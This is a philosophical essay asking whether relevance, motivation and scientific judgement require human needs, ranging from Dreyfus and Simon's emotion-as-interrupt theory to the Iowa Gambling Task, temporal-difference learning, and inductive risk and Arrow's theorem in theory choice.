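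An attention weight is not a judgement of relevance, and researchers disagree about how much the weights explain. But in a network built this way, one detail can determine the network's answer while the others have almost no effect. The network processes every fragment of the passage, but it does not search through everything it has learned, because it has no list to search. What it learned about grief and racing is in the same billions of numbers, and a passage about a bereaved jockey draws on both. Dreyfus quotes Taylor as saying that the human bettor does not store the possible mishaps as separate facts, and that they are "just generatable from the general grasp of the situation". Taylor meant to contrast people with computers, but his description fits a language model fairly well.

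Networks can also learn to rely on the wrong things. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that networks they had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. The networks could identify very accurately which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common among one hospital's patients than at the others, so the source of the image was a useful clue, though a radiologist would know that it is not a symptom. Dreyfus expected this kind of problem. In his 1992 introduction he accepted that networks can do without a list of facts, but argued that they would generalise as people do only if they shared our needs and had bodies like ours.

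The success of language models supports much of what Dreyfus said about the hand-written programs he attacked, since researchers got machines to converse fluently only after they stopped trying to write down the facts and rules. But it also shows that he was wrong about what computers could do without a body. He counted translating natural language and recognising varied and distorted patterns among the activities he called "totally intractable" for digital computers. He wrote that, as far as anyone could tell, a machine that used natural language would need a body "so that it could be at home in the world." He also saw no reason to suppose that anything without our embodied capacities could gain access to a world that people have organised around their needs. Language models have no bodies, yet they translate, take hints, and pick out the important point in most ordinary descriptions.

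His defenders can reply that the models learn what is relevant from people who do have needs. Human interests have filtered nearly everything the models learn from. A newspaper reports that a jockey's mother has died, but not how many hairs his horse has. This reply is probably true, and it supports a weak form of the dependence premise, because the models' judgements of relevance still originate in human needs. But it doesn't follow that whoever makes the judgements must have those needs. A person with no interest in racing can learn from bettors what matters in a race.

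### Selecting and caring

Dreyfus's argument combines two claims: that a system without needs cannot select what is relevant, and that nothing is relevant *to* such a system, since it has nothing to gain or lose. The second can be true without the first. A smoke alarm, for example, responds to smoke and not to music, even though it has nothing to gain or lose in a fire.

Researchers can test whether a system without needs selects what is relevant by examining its performance. They can bury a decisive detail in a long description, change which detail is decisive, move on to subjects new to the system, and compare its choices with people's. The AAAI-26 review pilot gives mixed evidence of this sort, since respondents rated the machine highly for finding errors but some doubted whether it could tell which were serious. Such tests cannot establish whether anything is relevant to the system itself,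 because a system that cared about nothing might select the same details. To settle that, we would have to know how the system works and what caring consists of, and philosophers disagree about the second. The performance inference, however, requires only that the system select what is relevant. An editor can use a report that identifies a paper's serious faults whether or not the referee cared.

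In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn." He thought that readers follow a story about shame or loyalty because they have a stake in their own lives and know what it is to let themselves down, so a machine without such a stake would miss the point. Language models now explain the point of such stories quite well. Few people believe that the models care about anything, and if they don't, a system can give the explanation without caring. Haugeland's followers may answer, perhaps rightly, that the models still do not understand what they explain, but this is no longer a prediction about what machines will fail to do.

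Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, took the success of machine learning into account in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" to mean the calculation and classification that current systems do, at which they may far surpass people. He used "judgement" to mean deliberate thought by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting well in it. If a map shows a bridge where there is only a river, a driver with judgement stops relying on the map, because she was trying all along to deal with the road itself. Smith thought that reckoning systems have no such commitment to the world beyond their representations, though he did not rule out that a machine might someday have it. He worried more that people would give reckoning systems work that calls for judgement.

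Some of what Smith asks for has observable effects, because a vehicle that never checks its map against the road will make mistakes where the map is wrong. Many AI agents now run the code they write and revise it when it fails. Smith could object that they do so without caring whether they are right, but then we can no longer tell judgement from reckoning by the quality of the work.

In *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020), the Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland updated Dreyfus's case for the age of big data. He argued that computers will never have humanlike intelligence unless they grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. He drew on Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge and on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that no amount of data about correlations can by itself reveal what causes what. Fjelland's conclusion is reasonable if "humanlike"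 means thinking the way people do, but it is much weaker as a limit on what machines can accomplish. A system with no childhood can still absorb a great deal of a culture from its writing, and agents that run experiments in software do act and observe the results, if only in a small part of the world.

In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues extended the argument beyond humans. They used "relevance realisation" to mean the way any organism, even a bacterium, picks out what matters to it in its surroundings. They distinguished small worlds, where somebody has already defined the problem, from the large world, where problems are ill-defined and an organism must first work out what it faces. An organism, they argued, has its own goals because it must constantly rebuild itself to stay alive. Since an algorithm has no such goals and works only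 in small worlds, they concluded that relevance realisation is not a computation.

If Jaeger and colleagues are right, knowing what matters requires needs, but not necessarily human ones. Their argument is doubtful where it moves from the origin of an organism's goals to what it takes to select relevant facts. A bacterium has needs but cannot tell a serious fault in a manuscript from a trivial one, while a language model, which has no needs as far as anyone knows, can do so some of the time. Their argument is stronger on who defines the problem, since a person usually does that before a machine starts work.

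### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, made the case against language models in particular. They divided human judgement into seven stages, from taking in a scene to reaching a verdict, and compared each with a stage in a language model's processing. They found a "fault line" at every stage, concerning in turn grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition (monitoring one's own uncertainty) and value. On motivation, they argued that emotions and goals direct people's thinking, while a model only transforms numbers, and that training on human ratings makes it behave as if it had preferences without giving it any. On value, they argued that a person's judgement is a commitment because she can lose a livelihood or a friendship by being wrong, whereas a model loses nothing.

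Most of this concerns caring, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues also drew conclusions about performance. They expected a model reading the transcript of a quarrel to mistake sarcasm for sincerity, or to treat "say that again and see what happens" as neutral. They acknowledged that recent models had become better at recognising sarcasm, although the improvement was fragile. Their main worry is a condition they named Epistemia, in which people accept a plausible answer instead of weighing the evidence, and feel that they know something without having judged it. They held that this persists even when the answers are accurate. If so, no test of accuracy could count for or against their view.

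In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) shared the worry but thought the comparison unfair. It sets a person with a body, colleagues, institutions and a reputation to lose against a bare model, without the instructions, search tools and users that surround it in practice. Much of the difference between them therefore comes from how the comparison is set up. People, too, mistake correlations for causes and feel surer than they should, and science copes because it has written records, replication and hostile reviewers. Astronomy depends on telescopes, although a telescope does not perceive as an astronomer does. Cabitza and Colombo would ask which part of the work people hand over, and who checks it and answers for it. They agreed that a language model has no purposes and no life of its own, so they did not dispute the claim about caring.

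The comparison is also uneven, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues described people in terms of goals and beliefs but models in terms of matrix operations. A neuroscientist could describe a person as cells exchanging chemicals, and nobody would infer that the person has no goals. Models may still have no goals of their own, but describing them as arithmetic doesn't show this.

### Who frames the problem?

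Some researchers who want to build better machines also support the value premise. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argued that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, not in the finished product. They listed seven features of this activity, including value-laden framing, which means deciding which problems are worth investigating and which moves are promising. They counted this as cognitive work in its own right and as "a judgment of value" that depends on the individual practitioner's developing judgement.

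Richardson and colleagues then classified nine kinds of AI agent and found that none carried out value-laden framing and eight did not even appear to. Coding agents, for instance, mostly settle on one reading of a vague request without mentioning that they have made a choice. The ninth kind, AI scientists, automates parts of research. They propose and rank hypotheses, but only within an objective that a person has set and by criteria fixed in advance, so the researchers said that these systems display framing without carrying it out. The classification rests on the researchers' reading of other people's work on idealised types of system, not on an experiment of their own. Their standard is also rather demanding, since a human referee gets her manuscript and criteria from the journal too. But she can object that the criteria miss what is important about the paper, and an AI scientist that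 only ranks hypotheses by its given criteria does not raise such objections.

Unlike Jaeger's group, Richardson and colleagues treated the gap as a design flaw. They proposed a debate in which one agent challenges how another has framed a problem, and the second is rewarded for changing its framing if the challenge is sound. They also proposed an agent that keeps its understanding of the problem separate from its current answer, so that failing a test could change that understanding. They have not built either. They also did not make framing depend on human needs. In their table of examples, natural selection provides the framing for a swarm of honeybees looking for a nest by determining what counts as a good site. If selection can do this for bees, sceptics need to explain why training could not do it for a machine. Jaeger's group could answer that bees die if they choose badly, while a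 machine just gets a lower score. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should prevent the machine from learning to choose well.

Richardson and colleagues also proposed a test in which people and machines get the same ill-posed problem, worded as if it had one answer but with too little information to determine one. They would score whether the solver notices this, considers other ways to frame the problem, and holds back from a confident reply. If machines without needs came to do this as well as people, on unfamiliar problems and without prompting, it would be very hard to maintain that selecting what matters requires needs. If they kept failing even after training designed for the purpose, that would be some evidence for the sceptics, although the training might have been bad. Even full marks would not show that a machine cared how the problem came out.

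## Can a machine have the motives and emotions that steer human thinking?

A thinker who can pick out the relevant facts still needs a reason to choose one problem over another, to persist with it, and to drop it when something more urgent comes up. In people, motives and emotions supply many of these reasons. If no machine could have anything that served the same purpose, the dependence premise would hold even if Dreyfus was wrong about relevance.

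Wolfe Mays's *Can Machines Think?* (1952), a reply to Turing's 1950 paper, objects that people think and will because they sense and feel. Mays held that nobody can separate feeling and "conation", an old word for striving, from thinking, even in mathematics. He defended the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had refused to accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Mays stressed the word "felt" because a bank of relays, or monkeys at typewriters, could also produce a sonnet. He compared this to a man picking the Derby winner by sticking a pin into the racing page, whom nobody would credit with good judgement.

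Mays admitted that, as far as logic goes, people and machines differ little in performance except in precision. His objection is therefore about whether machines think as people do, and gives no reason to expect worse results from them. He also disliked Turing's talk of rewarding and punishing a machine, and wondered whether it meant more than switching the power on and off. It did, because Turing's rewards changed what the machine did afterwards, whereas switching a lamp on and off does not change how it works. Mays could have accepted this and still complained that nothing in the machine enjoys the reward or minds the punishment.

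In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that human thinking is part of a process of growth and development. He also argued that it begins in close association with emotions and never entirely loses that association, and that almost everything people do serves several motives at once. A journal referee, for example, may want to protect readers, be fair to the authors, impress the editor and get home for dinner. Neisser found none of these three characteristics in any existing or planned program.

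### Simon's reply

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) agreed with Neisser's description of the programs, some of which Simon had built with Newell. He set out to answer the second and third claims and left growth for another paper. He presented his theory as an account of human behaviour, not of what computers can do. But he explained motives and emotions by describing how to organise a program that has them, so his theory is also a design for such a program.

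He started from the fact that people can attend to only a few things at once. The simplest way to control such a thinker is a hierarchy of goals. To walk to the 1400 block of a street, a program walks the length of a block, crosses the intersection, and repeats this until it arrives. Walking a block is a smaller program, which steps with the left foot, then the right, and checks for the end of the block. Every step serves the goal at the top, so the program is single-minded in a way that people are not. A speaker who wants to inform an audience also watches their faces, and may hope to please them or earn their love.

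A thinker with several goals must be able to leave one and move on to the next, and Simon described four ways in which a goal can end. Suppose our referee is checking a lemma. She may find the error she was looking for, which is achievement. She may become sure enough for a review, which Simon called satisficing, or accepting a result that is good enough. A chess program may do the same by settling for any move that wins at least a pawn. The referee may also use up the afternoon she had set aside and go with her best opinion so far, which is impatience, or try every method she knows without success, which is discouragement. A programmer can write these last two, despite their emotional names, as a time limit and a list of methods to try.

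A thinker can pursue several goals by putting them in a queue. A person who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish it before eating. This works only if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each arises well before it becomes critical. Hunger, for example, has to begin long before starvation. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, the thinker can also follow a fixed timetable.

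A single goal can also have many parts. Simon's example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats, with a knife and fork, roast beef that he has paid for. We usually say his goal is to satisfy his hunger, but when judging whether he has succeeded, we could equally say it is to dine in his dinner jacket. Chess programs of the time already chose moves by several criteria, including the safety of their pieces and control of the centre. Simon saw no reason why programmers could not add others, even aesthetic ones. He thought existing programs seemed single-minded largely because programmers had made the criteria too simple.

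### Emotion as an interrupt

Queues fail when a need cannot wait, as when a car comes round the corner and a pedestrian must react before finishing her train of thought. Simon therefore added a second process that checks for urgent events, either running alongside the first or taking very frequent turns with it. When it detects one, it sets the current goal aside and starts another program. Three kinds of event can trigger this interruption: a sudden change in the surroundings, such as a loud noise; a bodily need that has passed a threshold; and a memory or thought that arouses anxiety. Simon identified the interruption with much of what people call emotional behaviour.

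In his account, emotion usually helps. A trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching drops what he is doing and carries out a long, organised response. Emotion does harm when the alarm is so intense and persistent that it keeps interrupting that response too. The theory also explains why a beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced cyclist has learned to do both and is less often surprised. It also explains why we are more emotional in company, since other people are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings.

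Simon's theory is a good answer to Neisser about the control of thought. A machine can pursue several goals, weigh several criteria and drop what it is doing in an emergency, and programmers can say exactly how. Ordinary computers already interrupt their work in a simple way when somebody presses a key. But Simon's mechanism works only if the watching process can recognise what is urgent, which is easy when the signal is a loud bang but hard when it is an alarming sentence in a letter. Simon noted that people learn new triggers, but he did not explain how a program would learn to recognise such a sentence. His theory therefore depends on a solution to Dreyfus's problem of relevance, which it does not provide.

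Simon's theory is much weaker on feeling. He distinguished three effects of an interrupting event: new goals replace the old ones, the body becomes aroused, and the person feels an emotion. He dealt with the first and largely ignored the others, though he assumed that the arousal causes the feelings. He admitted that his theory probably did not cover the intense emotion a person can feel when listening to music, which need not interrupt anything. Yet he concluded that theories like his could "readily" include the close association between thought and feelings that Neisser had asked for. But he had shown only how to connect thought with interruption, and a machine could have every mechanism in his paper without feeling anything.

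### Patients who know better

Simon described emotion mostly as an interruption to reasoning. Neurologists later found evidence that people also choose badly without it. In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Their best-known patient, E.V.R., scored perfectly on a standard test of flexible reasoning. He solved social problems and ethical dilemmas described in words about as well as other people, but in his own life he kept making decisions that harmed him and did not learn from them.

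To measure this, Bechara and colleagues invented a card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing when the game will end. Every card from decks A and B wins $100, and every card from C and D wins $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, which the player cannot foresee. Over ten cards the penalties add up to $1,250 in deck A or B and $250 in deck C or D. Ten cards from A or B therefore lose $250 overall, while ten from C or D gain $250.

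The researchers compared E.V.R. and six patients who had similar brain damage with 44 healthy adults. The healthy adults tried all the decks and at first preferred the ones with bigger wins, but then switched to C and D. The patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the patients' choices. E.V.R. played just as badly when retested a month later, the next day, and six months after that. The difference between the patients and the healthy group was large, although there were only seven patients.

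The neurologist Antonio Damasio explained such results with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When people consider an option that has turned out badly before, they have a bodily reaction, perhaps without noticing it, that marks the option as bad. A positive marker works as an incentive. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues looked for these markers by measuring the electrical conductivity of players' skin, which rises when people sweat. They reported that before healthy players could say what was wrong with the risky decks, they had started to sweat when about to draw from them and had started to avoid them. The patients did not sweat in advance, and several of them kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

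### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players had known more than they reported. The original researchers had asked only broad questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Maia and McClelland repeated the task with 20 students, stopping them after 20 cards and then after every ten to ask them to rate each deck, estimate what it would pay, and name the one they would pick if they had to stick with a single deck. At every stage most students could identify one of the two decks that had paid best so far. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Another 20 students, who answered the original broad questions, gave results like those of the 1997 study.

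So the healthy players' success doesn't require unconscious markers. Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients might have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. In one of the bad decks, the first nine cards each win $100 with no penalty, and then comes a loss of $1,250. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy players.

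Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their hypothesis was about emotional signals, not about how much players consciously know. They argued that knowledge is not enough, because patients who knew which decks were bad still chose from them. They also argued that a person needs a signal to stop before abandoning an old choice, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the damaged area connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, so the signal need not pass through the body. They claimed that no evidence required the hypothesis, not that they had disproved it.

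The reordered decks are a serious problem for Damasio's account, because patients without markers should have failed that version too. On either explanation, though, the patients did not act on what they knew about the decks. This supports the value premise, at least for decisions, because someone who can describe the options correctly still needs an evaluation that affects what she does.

It gives less support to the dependence premise. Damasio himself allowed for an "as-if loop", in which the brain represents a bodily reaction that the body does not have, so even in his theory an actual bodily reaction is not always necessary. A very simple program could also play the card game well. It could draw ten cards from each deck, calculate the average results (−$25, −$25, +$25 and +$25), and then choose only from the two decks with the higher averages. People cannot easily calculate these averages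 in their heads while they play, so they may rely on feelings instead. But Bechara and colleagues noted that in some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

### Learning what a situation is worth

Most decisions are harder to evaluate than a deck of cards, because the result comes much later. A chess player may lose because of a move she made an hour earlier. A value function deals with this by estimating the reward still to come. One way to learn these estimates is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. After each step, the program corrects its estimate using this rule:

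V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the program was in, s′ is the one it has just reached, and r is any reward it received on the way. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is the error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus the value the program had predicted. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the program corrects in one update.

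For example, suppose the program enters situation s for the first time, with V(s) = 0. It then moves to s′, whose estimated value is already 10, and receives no reward on the way. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate for s is 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0] = 4.5. If this happens again, the error is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and the estimate rises to 6.75. With more repetitions it approaches 9. The program has learned to give s a high value although it has never received a reward there. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon used this method to learn backgammon by playing against itself, and it played almost as well as the best human players.

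The firing of dopamine neurons in the brain resembles the error in brackets. Wolfram Schultz recorded these neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the recordings with the temporal-difference rule. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discount, unexpected juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a light always comes before the juice, the neurons fire at the light instead. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the neurons hardly respond to it. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the neurons fire less than usual when the juice was due.

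This is good evidence that brains learn values in roughly the way the rule describes. It does not show that the error is a feeling, or that it works through sweating and a racing heart. But the two lines of research may well be connected, since Bechara and colleagues suggested that somatic markers influence thought partly through dopamine.

### Sutskever's comparison

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, connected emotions with value functions in an interview Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. He recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotions to brain damage. The man was articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what the machine-learning counterpart of emotions was, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing",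 but he didn't think there was a great analogy because value functions do not currently play a very prominent role in practice. He suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in a way "hardcoded by evolution".

The comparison fits the patients in the card game better than it fits the man with the socks. According to Bechara and colleagues, the patients still reacted emotionally, sweating after they won or lost money, but they did not react beforehand. They seem to have registered the reward r without forming a usable estimate V of what a deck would bring. Maia and McClelland's explanation also fits the rule, because a player who had learned high values for decks A and B and then failed to act on the later corrections would make the same mistakes. We therefore cannot use the rule to decide which explanation is right, but an engineer could reproduce either failure in a program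 and repair it.

A value function is still a poor model of emotion in general, because it gives only one number, and fear, anger and shame differ in more than how bad they are. A frightened person runs away and an angry one may attack, even if both would put the same low value on the situation. Simon's interrupts handle this better, since each kind of alarm can start its own response. A machine with both a value function and interrupts could estimate how well things are going and drop one task for another, which is a large part of what emotions do for human thinking.

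A machine may not even need a value function, its counterpart of emotion. Sutskever explained that when developers train a model on long problems, they commonly apply the grade for the finished solution to every step that led to it. A value function would let the model learn from a hopeless approach as soon as it recognised that the approach was hopeless. But he thought developers could do everything without a value function that they can do with one, "just more slowly". If he is right, machines without one would mainly need more time and computing power.

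Sutskever's remarks also bear on Neisser's claim about growth, which Simon had put aside. He thought current models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because she can immediately sense how badly she is doing and does not need a teacher to grade every turn. Sutskever wanted to build a system that would start out more like an eager student and keep learning at work. He thought this was possible because people do it, though he would not discuss how. Neisser was therefore right to list growth separately, and giving a finished mind a better control system would not make it grow.

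### Who set the drives?

Sceptics can accept all of this and reply that a system does not care about a number. The engineer chose the reward and could reverse its sign, and after more training the program would pursue whatever it used to avoid. When a chess program loses a piece, its estimate falls, but nothing in the program is worried. Mays made this complaint about Turing's rewards, and Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn applies too.

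Language models make the sceptics' case a little stronger. They receive rewards, including the scores from a reward model, during training. When the finished model reviews a paper, it normally receives no reward for getting the review right, whereas a human referee can want to get it right while she is writing. One could reply that training has left the model with a disposition to write good reviews, and that such a disposition is all anyone observes of the referee's wish. But this reply only addresses behaviour, and doesn't show that the model cares about getting the review right, which is what the sceptics were asking about.

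The usual reply is that people did not choose their drives either. Natural selection made hunger unpleasant because animals that ignored it left fewer offspring, and it gave parents a strong attachment to their children for much the same reason. A mother's love is still her own even though selection favoured it, so a drive's coming from outside does not prove that its owner lacks it.

A sceptic might object that evolution had no purpose, whereas an engineer sets a machine's reward to serve her own purposes. This difference does not seem to matter. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep for the shepherds' benefit, and a collie still wants to herd. The reply from evolution is therefore sound, but it only removes a reason for denying that machines care, and gives no reason to think that they do. Our reasons for believing that the collie wants to herd include its restlessness when it has nothing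 to chase and its nervous system, which is much like ours. A programmer could give a machine the restlessness with Simon's interrupts and a value function. Whether the machine would then want anything depends on how much of our confidence about the collie rests on its nervous system, and nobody has a test for that.

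## Is there a value-free method for weighing evidence and choosing theories?

Scientists try to keep motives and emotions out of their conclusions, however much these affect what they choose to work on. If any thinking is free of value judgements, the weighing of scientific evidence should be. A value-free method for weighing evidence would refute the value premise for some of the most demanding work people do, and a programmer could hope to write that method as a program.

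By the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers admitted that values affect which problems scientists take up. As Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, they separated the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which people test them. They held that only reason and evidence should count in justification.

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"), Rudner (1953) claimed that values belong in justification too. He reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses that no evidence ever completely verifies, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be, he argued, depends on how morally bad a mistake would be. He did not argue from the choice of problems, because opponents could reply that a scientist makes this choice before the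 science begins.

We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison, but we could be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Statisticians make a similar decision whenever they choose a significance level. At the 5% level, a test gives a false positive about one time in twenty when there is no effect. Rudner quoted a textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

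### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. A little arithmetic shows how it sets the standard of evidence. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the hypothesis is true. Accepting it if it is false costs C1, rejecting it if it is true costs C2, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected cost of accepting is then (1 − p)C1, and the expected cost of rejecting is pC2. Someone who wants the lower expected cost should accept when

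(1 − p)C1 < pC2.

Adding pC1 to both sides gives C1 < p(C1 + C2), so she should accept when

p > C1/(C1 + C2).

Suppose the evidence makes it 95% probable that a batch of the drug is safe, and that releasing a poisonous batch would be 99 times as bad as throwing away a good one. The threshold is 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99, so she should reject the hypothesis. Accepting it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, against 0.95 for rejecting it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be for belt buckles, the threshold is 0.5 and she should accept the hypothesis on the same evidence.

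A computer can do this calculation instantly if it is given the probability and a measure of how bad each error would be. Tests on the drug supply the probability, but they can't establish how many wasted batches are as bad as one poisoning.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys, but the hypothesis that the batch is safe does not specify who will receive it. Suppose the doctor considers using an unsafe batch 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and the vet considers it 9 times as bad. The doctor should then use the vaccine only if the probability that it is safe is above 0.99, and the vet only if it is above 0.9. If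 the probability is 0.95, the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor should not, so a scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis for both would be wrong for one of them. The problem is worse for a law of physics, because people will rely on it in countless decisions that nobody can foresee. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let others judge how bad each error would be.

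This is a sensible division of labour. A weather service does the same when it gives a 30% chance of rain and lets people decide whether to take an umbrella.

Rudner had already considered this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. Jeffrey seems right on this narrow point, because having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a claim about it, just as a thermometer can register 20 degrees without anyone accepting a theory of thermometers.

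Rudner's objection is more persuasive when we look at how scientists arrive at a probability. In a 2000 paper, Douglas discussed studies in which pathologists looked for tumours on liver slides from rats given dioxin, a toxic chemical. Different pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. If a pathologist counts the borderline cases as tumours, dioxin will look more dangerous, and the public is more likely to get protection it may not need. If she doesn't, industry benefits and people may get cancer. Either choice affects any probability the researchers go on to report.

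She could instead give a probability for each slide, but nobody can do this for everything. *Giving up Certainties* recounts the philosopher Gilbert Harman's point that n basic statements have 2^n combinations, each of which might need a probability. Thirty statements give more than a billion combinations. Even with shortcuts, people and computers have to take a great deal for granted.

Scientists who advise governments also have to put their results into a usable form. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion partly on this ground. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66% and "very likely" if it is at least 90%. If the evidence supports a probability of roughly 90%, the panel has to choose between the two terms. It is hard to see how it could choose without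 considering whether it would be worse to overstate the danger or understate it.

Jeffrey's reply therefore works for the final decision but not for all the smaller ones before it. It also assumes a way to derive probabilities from evidence, and Jeffrey admitted that no satisfactory theory of this existed. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to determine by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. But his system offered many functions for calculating this, and he described the choice among them as a practical decision.

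### Five criteria and no single formula

Scientists rarely calculate such functions when they choose between theories. *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (Kuhn, 1977) lists five things they look for. A theory should be accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with observation. It should be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, explaining more than the facts that prompted it. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. Finally, it should be fruitful, leading to new findings.

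Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria but cannot determine the right choice from them alone, partly because the criteria are imprecise. Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, needed only one circle per planet to explain the main features of their movements, such as their occasional backward motion. Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, needed two. In that sense Copernicus's theory was simpler. But an astronomer who wanted to predict where Mars would be on a given night had to do just as much calculating with either theory.

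The criteria can also conflict. Accuracy didn't favour Copernicus's system until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a stationary earth to explain why stones fall and how water pumps work. Even on accuracy alone, each of two rival theories can do better on different facts. In eighteenth-century chemistry, the oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction. The rival theory, that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, hardly dealt with weights, but it could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists could reasonably disagree about which success mattered more.

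Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that Kuhn thought there were many acceptable formulas for combining the criteria, each giving them different weights, and no neutral way to pick one. Kuhn's claim is easy to misread as nearly the reverse, that no formula could combine the criteria.

Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to calling the criteria "values", because people may choose their values as they please, and two people with contradictory values need not be mistaken. He thinks an appeal to simplicity is a convenient substitute for background facts. For example, an astronomer who fits a simple curve to a few sightings of a comet is relying on how gravity makes comets move. If Norton is right, someone who gives simplicity too much weight has made a mistake that evidence could correct. She is still making a value judgement in the broad sense,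 because she is judging what is important, but her judgement can be true or false. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, also thinks scientific norms can be reliable guides to the truth, but that scientists still need deliberative judgement to decide which norms are relevant and how much each should count.

### When the criteria vote

Okasha noticed that choosing a theory by several criteria has the same structure as an election. Each criterion is like a voter who ranks the theories from best to worst. Suppose there are three theories, A, B and C, and three criteria:

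| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

If we go by the majority of criteria, A beats B because it is more accurate and has broader scope. B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, but C beats A on simplicity and scope. So whichever theory we choose, another does better on most of the criteria.

Majority voting is only one rule, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is general. He considered every rule that turns separate rankings into an overall ranking, and set four conditions. Applied to theories, they are:

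- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
- Unanimity: if one theory beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- Independence: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always prevails over the rest.

With three or more theories, no rule satisfies all four. Suppose, for example, that we give each theory two points for a first place and one for a second. In the table, every theory gets three points. Now suppose that C turns out to be less simple than A, and nothing else changes. A then has four points and B still has three, which violates independence because the order of A and B on each criterion is the same as before.

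Okasha's argument is therefore more threatening than Kuhn's, because Arrow's theorem seems to leave scientists with no reasonable formula for choosing theories, whereas Kuhn left them with too many. Since scientists apparently do choose theories rationally, most replies try to identify which of Arrow's conditions they can do without.

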